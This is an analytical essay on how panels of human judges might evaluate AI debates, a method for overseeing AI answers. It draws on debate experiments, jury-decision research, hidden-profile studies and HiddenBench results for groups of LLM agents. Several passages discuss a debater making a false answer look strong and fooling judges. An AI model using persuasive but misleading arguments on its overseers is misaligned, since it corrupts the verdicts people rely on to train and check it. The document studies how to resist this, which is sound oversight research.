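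Two trials on different questions cannot show that the interruptions made the difference. In a larger experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished transcript or commented between rounds, which suggests that interruptions often don't matter. This may be because judges of story questions mainly lack passages from the text, which an honest debater has every reason to supply unasked. But debaters can't tell that a judge has misunderstood the question unless the judge reveals it. Even in human debates where the judge could speak, Michael and colleagues traced 17% of the wrong verdicts partly to a judge who had misread or misinterpreted the question.

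Judges who could choose when to stop also sometimes stopped too early. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to wait one more round. On a panel, another member might suggest waiting.

Independent voters cannot all question the debaters as a single judge can. Either one voter asks questions for the whole group and everyone reads the same transcript, or each voter questions the debaters in a separate debate.

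### Which errors more judges would cancel

Both teams that used human judges and hidden stories reviewed the wrong verdicts and noted what contributed to each. A verdict could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts, Michael and colleagues | Share of wrong debate verdicts, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
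| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |

Overlooking an argument and accidentally entering the wrong answer are mostly random errors. Accidental entries contributed to 4% of the wrong debate verdicts in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. A second judge reading the same transcript would probably not make the same error, so a majority vote would cancel many of them.

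But a false intuition that many people have, like the one that misleads Ruth and Omar, is a shared bias. The deference that Recchia and colleagues observed is also likely to be shared, because hearing that the AI is usually right pushes every judge towards its answer. The beliefs in the COVID-19 experiment could be a shared bias on some panels but not others. Sceptics on a panel could all make the same errors, while a mixed panel would do better if its sceptical and mainstream judges go wrong on different claims.

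If the honest debater leaves out the decisive quotation, having more people judge the same transcript would not help much. Running the debate again might, because the debater could choose a better quotation the second time.

This complicates the most striking evidence for pooling human judges. Khan and colleagues combined several people's answers to the same question and found that weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Five judges who were each right 88% of the time and erred independently would reach 98.6% by simple majority, so the judges seem to have shared few errors. But the AI systems generated a new debate for each judge, so pooling may have cancelled out the judges' mistakes, the debaters' poorly chosen quotations, or both. Khan and colleagues did not settle which mattered more. There were also only 47 questions, so the remaining error amounts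 to one or two of them.

To separate the causes, an experimenter could give one transcript to several judges and a fresh transcript to each of several others. If pooling verdicts helped only in the second group, the debaters' mistakes would be the main problem. If it failed in both, the judges would probably share a bias, or the false answer would be easier to defend.

### One good judge or several average ones

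A single judge costs the least. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours of work, which produced about 6,500 judgements. That is at least nine minutes, or about $5.40, per judgement. A developer could spend money on finding and training better judges instead of paying for more voters.

A single judge is also clearly responsible for the verdict. Khan and colleagues made every judge explain each decision in writing. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after each debate and ranked them on a leaderboard, so that they could learn from their mistakes. Organisers can do the same with independent voters, but when a panel deliberates and gets the answer wrong, it is harder to tell whose reasoning failed.

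Judges in these experiments received modest training. Those hired by Khan and colleagues practised on 24 easier questions and saw the right answers. The researchers first tried to teach them realistic confidence with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but many judges decided it was best to always claim maximum confidence. The researchers then dropped the score and had the judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game instead. In the main test, the judges were somewhat underconfident when judging debates. A developer who kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence would have kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

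Irving and Askell hoped that researchers would find "superjudges", like the superforecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified among amateur forecasters of world events. The superforecasters stayed accurate over several years and improved with practice. The human debates of Michael and colleagues offer some support for the idea. Average accuracy was 84%, but every judge in the top half scored at least 90%, and the top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them.

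Some of that perfect score is luck. Judges whose true accuracy is 92% would get 36 debates in a row right about once in twenty attempts, and picking the top two judges after seeing the results makes a perfect score more likely. Three judges with the average accuracy of 84% would reach 93% by majority vote if their errors were independent. On ordinary debates, adding two average judges may improve accuracy about as much as finding one excellent judge.

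The comparison changes when the wrong side argues well. In the invented example with two kinds of debate, judges were right in 70% of ordinary debates and 35% of misleading ones. Suppose the 35% averages two groups of judges. One judge in four tends to see the trick and is right in 80% of misleading debates, while the others are right in 20%. All judges are equally accurate on ordinary debates, and their errors are independent within each kind of debate.

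| Judges | Ordinary debates (four fifths) | Misleading debates (one fifth) | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | 70.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% |
| Three picked at random | 78.4% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Nine picked at random | 90.1% | 17.2% | 75.5% |
| One who tends to see the trick | 70.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Three who tend to see the trick | 78.4% | 89.6% | 80.6% |

Nine random judges beat one selected judge overall, but they let more than four times as many lies succeed in misleading debates. Voting also makes selected judges, but not random ones, more accurate on misleading debates.

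It is hard to find judges who can see through a debater's trick. Khan and colleagues wanted a way to select them that would work when nobody knows the right answers, so they compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the consensus and graded the written explanations. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations were poor, which left 21 of 30. When they later checked the verdicts against the true answers, ranking the candidates by accuracy gave a very similar order to ranking them by agreement.

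Filtering judges by agreement works when the consensus is usually right. In the example, the judges who see the trick agree with the others on ordinary debates as often as anyone does, but disagree with them on misleading ones. The filter would therefore rank them lowest, and would have removed Ines and kept Ruth and Omar. Grading the explanations might have kept Ines too, if the grader understood the point about the gravely ill patients.

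A safer test uses questions to which the developer knows the answers and on which the false side has a strong case. It needs a fair number of them, since a judge's score on 50 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points when the true accuracy is near 84%. Irving and Askell thought that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between subjects even where expertise does not, but they treated this as a question for experiment. If it does not transfer, a judge selected on stories or medical claims may be no better than average on questions without an answer key, which are the ones for which developers most need debate.

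## How trial juries turn first votes into verdicts

A trial jury resembles a deliberating panel in an AI debate more closely than any other group researchers have studied at length. Several laypeople listen to two trained advocates, then talk in private until they agree on a verdict or give up. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated. About two thirds of the studies used mock juries, in which students, local residents or people called for jury duty judge a trial staged for research. Researchers can rarely observe real deliberations. A University of Chicago project taped several in 1955, and after a public outcry the federal government and most states barred researchers from the jury room.

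### From the first ballot to the verdict

Two members of the Chicago project, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. Devine and colleagues recount that the verdict most jurors favoured on that ballot became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel wrote of deliberation that "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

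Waters and Hans (2008), in *A Jury of One*, examined 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority, such as eight of twelve, voted to convict on the first ballot, and acquitted 87% of the time when a similar majority voted to acquit.

Juries often discuss a case a good deal before their first ballot, so the fact that verdicts usually match that ballot is weak evidence that a developer could save the judges' time by taking a majority vote without discussion. In one set of mock juries that Devine and colleagues describe, 28% voted as soon as they entered the room, 35% discussed the evidence at length first, and the rest did something in between. In the trials that Waters and Hans examined, 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation, and 20% said they had only begun to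 lean towards a side then. A ballot held an hour into the discussion already includes part of its effect. Strong evidence also produces both a large first majority and a verdict for the same side, even if no juror persuades another. Carro and colleagues collected their judges' answers before the judges spoke to each other, which makes those answers a better baseline than a first ballot for measuring the effect of discussion.

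Jurors can join a unanimous verdict that they privately disagree with. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have returned as a one-person jury. By the most cautious count, 38% of juries included at least one person who would have decided differently from the group, and by another count 54% did. Some jurors may have reported the opinion they held before deliberating, so some of those counted may have been persuaded rather than giving in. A developer who records only a panel's agreed verdict would miss this disagreement, but could detect it with little extra effort by asking every judge for a private answer afterwards.

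Majorities may win partly because they make more arguments. In a 1984 mock-jury experiment by Garold Stasser and others, two thirds of the jurors began on one side, but in some groups two members of that majority argued for the other side. According to Devine and colleagues, jurors changed their minds in line with the number of arguments for each verdict, not the initial headcount. In other mock juries that considered three charges in a row, what jurors said had the most influence on the first charge, and Devine and colleagues suggest that the size of the majority mattered more in later votes. A panel that judges one debate after another might also come to rely more on the size of the majority.

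### Social decision schemes

In *Group decision and social interaction*, the psychologist James Davis (1973) proposed social decision schemes as a general way to describe how groups turn their members' opinions into a decision. A scheme gives the probability of each group decision for every way the members can split before discussion. It leaves out what anyone says during the discussion.

For a panel of k judges choosing between a true and a false answer, the scheme consists of one number for each possible split. Let d(m) be the probability that the panel chooses the true answer when m of its members start out right, and let π(m) be the probability of that split. The panel's accuracy is then:

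accuracy = Σ π(m) d(m), for m from 0 to k

If the judges err independently and each is right with probability p, π(m) is the same C(k, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ as in Condorcet's theorem. Condorcet's majority vote is the special case, which researchers call "majority wins", where d(m) is 1 when more than half the judges start out right and 0 otherwise. Under "truth wins", d(m) is 1 if at least one judge starts out right, because that judge can show the others why the answer is correct.

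Suppose twelve judges hear the hospital debate, and before discussion eight choose South and four choose North. Under "majority wins" the panel chooses South, which is wrong. Under "truth wins" it chooses North, because the four can explain the point about the gravely ill patients and the other eight accept it. If eight had started with North and four with South, both schemes would give North, since they differ only when the true answer starts in the minority.

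The difference is large in the invented example where each judge is right in 70% of ordinary debates and 35% of misleading ones. A panel of three has something to discuss only when one judge disagrees with the other two.

| When one judge disagrees with the other two | Ordinary debates (four fifths) | Misleading debates (one fifth) | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone judge never prevails ("majority wins") | 78.4% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
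| The lone judge prevails one time in ten | 75.9% | 30.2% | 66.7% |
| The lone judge prevails one time in three | 70.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% |
| The lone judge prevails if right, never if wrong ("truth wins") | 97.3% | 72.5% | 92.3% |

If lone dissenters win one time in three whether they are right or wrong, the panel is as accurate as a single judge. If they win more often than that, the panel does better than a single judge on misleading debates but worse on ordinary ones, and its overall accuracy keeps falling as they win more. A panel therefore gains little from being open to dissent in general, but a great deal if dissenters win more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

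In real juries, large majorities win nearly nine times in ten and some of the remaining juries fail to agree, so the closest row is the one in which the lone judge prevails one time in ten. Trial records don't show who was right, so nobody can tell from them whether minorities with the right answer do better than minorities with the wrong one. "Truth wins" can only be tested on tasks with a known answer, and it describes some of those tasks well.

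Jury studies have measured how often each split in the first vote leads to each verdict. Devine and colleagues pooled the counts from about two dozen studies, most of them laboratory experiments.

| First votes for guilty | Twelve-person juries: guilty / not guilty / hung | Six-person juries: guilty / not guilty / hung |
|---|---|---|
| Five in six | 65% / 0% / 35% | 83% / 3% / 14% |
| Two in three | 29% / 18% / 53% | 45% / 20% / 35% |
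| Half | 24% / 39% / 37% | 15% / 52% / 33% |
| One in three | 0% / 68% / 32% | 3% / 79% / 17% |
| One in six | 0% / 93% / 7% | 1% / 92% / 7% |

Of the 17 twelve-person juries that began with eight votes for guilty and four for not guilty, 5 convicted, 3 acquitted and 9 hung, meaning they could not agree on a verdict. "Majority wins" and "two-thirds majority, otherwise acquit", which had been the best-supported scheme for juries until then, both predict 17 convictions. Devine and colleagues conclude that a majority for conviction leads fairly reliably to a conviction only once it reaches somewhere between three quarters and five sixths of the jury. The twelve-person figures come from small samples, between 14 and 38 juries for each split in the table, and mock juries hang far more often than real ones.

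In a 1981 experiment by Norbert Kerr, mock juries moved toward agreement slowly at first, sped up as they got closer to it, and rarely changed direction. The direction of the first switch between sides predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did.

### The pull towards acquittal

In the table, juries that begin with a two-thirds majority for acquittal hardly ever convict, while those with the same majority for conviction often acquit or hang. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, measured this difference by combining the results of earlier mock-jury studies. According to Devine and colleagues, there were twelve studies, in which two-thirds majorities for conviction got their verdict 67% of the time and two-thirds majorities for acquittal 94% of the time. The figures for the six-person juries in the table are similar if hung juries are excluded,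 at 69% and 96%.

MacCoun and Kerr suspected that the legal standard of proof caused the shift towards acquittal. Jurors in a criminal trial may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, so a juror arguing for acquittal has to establish one reasonable doubt, while a juror arguing for conviction has to remove them all. To test this, they formed groups of four with two members on each side. Some groups heard the usual instruction about reasonable doubt, and others heard the standard for civil cases, a preponderance of the evidence, under which jurors decide only which side is more likely to be right. Groups with the reasonable-doubt instruction leaned towards acquittal, but the others favoured neither side. People who wrote down arguments for both verdicts alone did not become more lenient, so the shift depended on discussion.

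The pull towards acquittal is harder to find in real juries. The 89% and 87% in the trials that Waters and Hans examined show no sign of it. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, also found no evidence of it in 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that the field studies had coded their data in a way that would hide the effect. After correcting for this, they found it in three sets of real trials, though it was weaker than in the laboratory. They think the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in the close cases that experimenters choose, so a default towards acquittal has less effect.

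A debate between two answers has no such default. The judge must choose the answer that is more likely to be right, and wrongly choosing North is as bad as wrongly choosing South. Civil juries use the same standard, and MacCoun and Kerr found no tilt toward either side under it. A debate panel should therefore not favour either answer merely because of how the question is put, but if the panel splits evenly, it has no safe verdict to fall back on.

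When the two sides of a debate have different roles, developers could build in a default verdict. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decided whether Alice's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Telling the judge to accept Alice's answer only if no reasonable doubt remained would probably lead to rewards for fewer wrong answers, but also for fewer right ones. The jury results suggest that discussion would strengthen this effect.

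### Panel size

In the 1970s the US Supreme Court allowed juries with fewer than twelve members, reasoning that they would perform no differently. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) tested this by combining 17 studies, covering about 2,000 six-person and twelve-person juries. Devine and colleagues report that the larger juries deliberated longer, by 20 minutes on average and by 44 minutes in the three studies of real juries. Members of small juries took part more, and more equally. Large juries were much more likely to include someone from an ethnic minority.

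That last result follows from probability, and the same reasoning applies to any uncommon point of view. In the earlier example, one judge in four tends to see through a misleading argument. A random panel of three includes at least one such judge 58% of the time, a panel of six 82% of the time and a panel of twelve 97% of the time. Under "truth wins", one such judge is enough for the panel to reach the right answer, but under "majority wins", the other eleven members of a panel of twelve can outvote that judge.

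For most first-vote splits in the table of pooled counts, larger juries hung at least slightly more often than smaller ones. When two thirds of the first votes were for guilty, 53% of twelve-person juries hung, compared with 35% of six-person juries. This agrees with Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, which describes larger juries as less able to reach a decision, but Devine and colleagues write that the larger juries in the meta-analysis hung less.

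The evidence that larger juries are more accurate is even weaker. Florida Tech says they make fewer erroneous decisions, but Devine and colleagues report that the meta-analysis found them no more likely to reach the "correct" verdict. The meta-analysis counted a verdict as correct if most people in the population would have preferred it. If most people were fooled by South's totals, this measure would count a verdict for South as correct, so it cannot show whether a larger panel resists a persuasive but wrong argument.

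### Unanimity or a majority

Courts differ on whether a jury must be unanimous. Devine and colleagues found eleven studies that compared unanimity with a weaker requirement, usually agreement by two thirds or five sixths of the jurors. Juries that did not need unanimity finished sooner and hung less often. They also tended to stop talking once they had enough votes, so a dissenter's point might go unheard. In one mock-jury study in the review, requiring unanimity led jurors to disagree more and share more information. Jurors who had to be unanimous were also more confident that the verdict was correct, although nobody could check whether it was. The effects on verdicts were small and probably limited to cases where neither side was clearly stronger.

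Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can distort voting when jurors consider when their vote will make a difference. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each of twelve jurors independently forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. If conviction needs all twelve votes, a juror who has the impression that the defendant is innocent can change the outcome only when the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven are voting on their own impressions, the evidence is eleven impressions of guilt against one of innocence, and the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The juror should therefore ignore their own impression and vote guilty.

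But the other jurors can reason in the same way, and then their guilty votes are much weaker evidence of what they think. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that when jurors take this into account, the unanimity rule can make a jury likely both to convict an innocent defendant and to acquit a guilty one. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise as the jury grows.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Contrary to the theory's prediction, their groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. They explain the results with a model in which people usually choose the better vote but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

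*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) also offered a theoretical reply, adding two features of real trials to the model: juries can hang, which leads to a mistrial, and jurors can talk to each other. If acquittal also requires all twelve votes, a juror's vote matters when the other eleven want to acquit as well, and in that case a private impression of innocence is probably right. This gives jurors a reason to vote as they believe. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect discussion. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes him as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought, which fits poorly with the mock jury that shared more information under that rule.

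On a debate panel that must agree, Ines might reason like the strategic juror and think that if Ruth and Omar both choose South, they may have noticed something she missed. But the odds of 4,800 to 1 depend on independent impressions, and judges who read the same transcript don't have those. In the extreme case where the other eleven jurors share the same source of error, their votes count as one. The juror then has one impression of guilt to weigh against one of innocence, so the odds are even. Judges who know that their colleagues are likely to make similar errors have less reason to abandon their own reading.

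A developer who requires consensus also has to decide what to do with a hung panel. Making the panel continue puts pressure on the minority. The developer could instead reward neither debater, which wastes the panel's time but keeps a doubtful verdict out of training.

### Voting procedure and membership

The way a jury collects its votes can affect which side gives in. In a 1988 experiment by Davis and several co-authors, six-person mock juries began with three members on each side. The juries acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors for acquittal voted first, 69% when everyone voted at once, and 61% when the jurors for conviction voted first. All the jurors knew the same case, so the juries differed only in which votes, if any, jurors heard before casting their own. A debate panel can easily avoid this effect by collecting all the votes at once.

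Dividing the panel into smaller groups has a stronger effect. Tatsuya Kameda and a co-author set up six-person juries that were split four to two in a case that could end in the death penalty. Some juries first met in two groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. Devine and colleagues report that these juries never chose the death penalty and usually deadlocked, whereas juries that met as six from the start usually chose it. Meeting in smaller groups let the two dissenters talk with each other before they faced the full majority. This would protect Ines if one other judge had noticed the same flaw, but it would also protect two judges who shared a mistake.

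The effect of mixed membership is less certain. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) had mock juries consider the trial of a Black defendant. There were 29 six-person juries, 14 all White and 15 racially mixed (Brown Daily Herald, *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds*, 2006). The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. Black jurors' contributions did not fully explain the difference, because White jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors on mixed juries than on all-White ones. The two kinds of jury reached similar final decisions, but with so few juries, only a very large difference in verdicts would have stood out from chance.

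In the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, mainstream and sceptical judges decided separately. The jury study suggests that a panel with members from both groups might discuss more of the evidence than either group would alone, partly because its members would expect somebody to object. However, the study cannot show that the verdicts would be more accurate.

### Group polarization

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already favour, which psychologists call group polarization. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied this with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service, in more than 500 mock juries. The jurors first judged individually how a defendant should be punished, then deliberated and agreed on a group judgment. Some judgments were ratings on a severity scale and others were sums of money.

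Schkade and colleagues found that discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower on the rating scale. When juries awarded money, the award was systematically higher than the median of what their members had chosen before the discussion. If six jurors would privately award between $100,000 and $1 million, with a median of $400,000, their jury would tend to settle on more than $400,000. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that an argument for a higher award persuades people more easily than an argument for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic, although one might have expected averaging six opinions to steady them.

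A debate verdict cannot overshoot in this way because it has only two possible values, but the judges' confidence can. Before any discussion, Ines reports a confidence of 95 in North, while Ruth and Omar report 40 and 45 in South, so a confidence-weighted vote favors North by 95 to 85. If Ruth and Omar talk first and encourage each other until they report 70 and 75, the vote favors South by 145 to 95, even though neither has learned anything new. A developer who wants both a discussion and a weighted vote should therefore record confidence before and after the discussion.

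Higher awards are easier to argue for in a group, but nobody has shown that they are fairer. The case for South is also easier to argue than the case for North. Anyone on the panel can repeat that more of South's patients come home, but the reply requires two percentages for each hospital and an explanation of why they matter.

### How often juries are right

Trials seldom reveal the true answer, so Kalven and Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 trials what verdict they would have given without a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 of the trials from the four cities that Waters and Hans studied. Its judges wrote down their own verdicts before hearing the jury's. Both comparisons count half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

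| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Agreement between judges and juries changed little over half a century, but it varied widely by place, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. When they disagreed, it was usually the judge who would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues think jurors demand stronger evidence to convict than judges do, since neither complicated evidence nor complicated law explained much of the disagreement. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and judges might have chosen differently if their decisions would send someone to prison.

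The rate at which judge and jury agree limits how accurate they can be on average. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so with 78% agreement their average accuracy cannot exceed 78% + 22%/2 = 89%. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time. But they heard the same witnesses and lawyers, so a misleading witness could fool both. That trial would count as agreement, and their true accuracy would be lower than the calculation suggests. A developer who checked a panel's verdicts against an expert who had read the same debate would face the same problem.

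Even complete knowledge of the crime would not always settle whether the verdict was right, because a jury that acquits a guilty defendant on thin evidence has followed the law. In a debate over a question with a known answer, the verdict can simply be checked against that answer. Prosecutors also mostly bring cases they expect to win, so a first majority for conviction often has strong evidence behind it. A first majority deserves less trust in debates used for training, because one side may have learned to make a false answer look strong.

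Researchers can check whether jurors are right about what the witnesses said and what the judge's instructions mean. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at going over the facts and catching each other's factual errors. They are much worse at understanding the law. Jurors who have deliberated understand their instructions only somewhat better than people who have not, and serious misunderstandings are common.

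A debate panel should therefore be better at catching overlooked evidence, which any member can quote from the transcript, than at correcting a false intuition like Ruth and Omar's. They have read every figure correctly but compare the hospitals wrongly, which is closer to misunderstanding an instruction than to forgetting what a witness said.

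## What groups fail to share in hidden-profile experiments

A panel member who spots a flaw in an argument can correct the others only by mentioning it. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study how often people mention what they know. The experimenter divides the facts about a decision so that those each member receives favour the wrong option, while all the facts together favour the right one. Facts given to every member are called shared, and those given to only one are called unshared.

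*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with three group members, two options and eleven equally convincing facts. Seven facts (a1 to a7) favour option A and four (b1 to b4) favour option B.

| Member | Known facts for A | Known facts for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Omar | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
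| Ines | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Without discussion, every member would vote for B. In a discussion, nobody can add a new fact in favor of B, and each member would prefer A after hearing just two of the four facts for A that only the others know.

### The student election

Stasser and Titus asked university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points and all four bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one bad one. A third set of groups received facts meant to make two members prefer B and two prefer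 C. The experimenters told everyone that other members might have different information.

Of the 18 groups whose members each had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. In the groups whose facts pointed to B, discussion raised the share of members who wrongly favoured B from 61% to 75%. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts all included at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

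Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts also made better decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give the correlation as 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Part of this correlation may arise because members who already favour the right option have more reason to mention facts that support it.

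In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three estimate students' course grades from short descriptions, first alone and then together. Facts known to all three members influenced the joint estimate more than facts known to only one. This difference disappeared when Gigone and Hastie accounted for the members' earlier estimates. A fact known to all three had already influenced three estimates before the discussion, and the group largely combined those estimates. The joint estimates were no more accurate than the average of the individual ones.

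### Why unshared facts have so little effect

A shared fact is more likely to come up in discussion than an unshared one, which only one member knows, because more people can mention it. If each member of a group of three mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, independently of the others, an unshared fact comes up 40% of the time and a shared one 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. In a group of twelve, a shared fact is almost certain to come up, while an unshared one still has a 40% chance. Stasser and Titus based their explanation on this advantage and added that people mostly mention facts that support the option they prefer.

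Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, counted the facts that three-person groups mentioned in discussion. The groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts, which all three members knew, and 55% of the unshared facts, which only one member knew. If each member had independently had a 55% chance of mentioning each shared fact, the groups would have mentioned 91% of them, so having three people who could mention each shared fact is more than enough to explain the gap.

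Once somebody had raised a fact, groups also repeated it more often if it was shared (2.2 times on average) than if it was unshared (1.8 times). Other members can confirm a shared fact, but they have to take an unshared one on trust. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in *Social validation in group decision making* that people give more weight to a fact when others confirm it, but only if the fact contradicts their preference. In a hidden profile, the unshared facts contradict most members' preferences, so these facts would benefit most from confirmation, but no other member can confirm them. Groups may also favour shared facts for a social reason, since *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that members think more highly of each other's abilities when they mention things everyone knows.

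Some groups barely discuss the facts. They compare preferences and settle on the most popular option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded one group that chose a candidate without mentioning a single fact, because all three members had arrived with the same favourite.

A preference can also keep people from the right answer after they have learned all the facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, showed this with people who worked alone. In one condition, 16 people read one of three partly overlapping lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship and chose an applicant. They then read the other two lists, which two colleagues had supposedly received. In the end, 25% chose the best applicant, compared with 78% of the 18 people who received all three lists at once. Among ordinary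 groups of three, 1 in 15 chose the best applicant.

The samples are small, but the difference between 25% and 78% is large. Even if one member who saw the right answer could always convince the other two, 42% of three-person groups (0.75³) would still fail because no member saw it. Faulmüller and colleagues similarly conclude that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged all their information. They attribute this to the way people rate facts that support their choice more highly than facts that contradict it.

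### Remedies that worked and remedies that did not

One remedy is to discuss the facts before anyone reveals a preference. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave people full information, with or without invented reports of what the other members preferred. Nicholson and colleagues report that 61% found the right answer without these reports and 28% with them. In a further experiment with 60 face-to-face groups, 40% of those that exchanged facts first found the right answer, compared with 7% of those that exchanged preferences first. People who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts, and they did worse even when one of the other members favoured the right answer.

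Disagreement also helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates, and formed most of the groups based on which candidates the members already preferred. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members favour the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
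| Members disagree, and none favours the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one favours the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement, but they had tried to create it by handing out different facts, which only partly worked.

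A lone dissenter on a jury usually does far worse than 62%. But in this task every unshared fact favoured the dissenter's candidate, so the dissenter's case got stronger whenever another member shared a new one. Ines would have the same advantage only if Ruth and Omar had noticed other weaknesses in the argument for South.

Assigning people to disagree has had mixed results. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a procedure in which each of three members argued for a different candidate (*Information sampling and group decision making*). According to Nicholson and colleagues, groups using it mentioned more unshared facts but did not make better decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict.

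Nicholson and colleagues list assigned expertise among the few remedies that improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. They cite a 1995 study by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which groups had a clearer idea of which member knew what. In their own experiments, Nicholson and colleagues also improved both by asking groups to imagine that their hiring decision had failed and to explain why. Changing the size of the group or making it answer to an outside audience improved neither.

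Whether members know each other can also matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, because they combined their opinions. But groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when critical clues were unshared, because they pooled what they knew.

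### Hidden profiles in groups of AI models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. In one task, four agents choose where to send evacuees. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

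On three such tasks, 12.5% of human participants were right before the discussion and 38.5% after it, while 60.4% were right when they had all the facts from the start. For agents running GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time, and single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Groups running the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, were right 67% of the time. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well it did in a group. These models are now old, and newer ones may share more.

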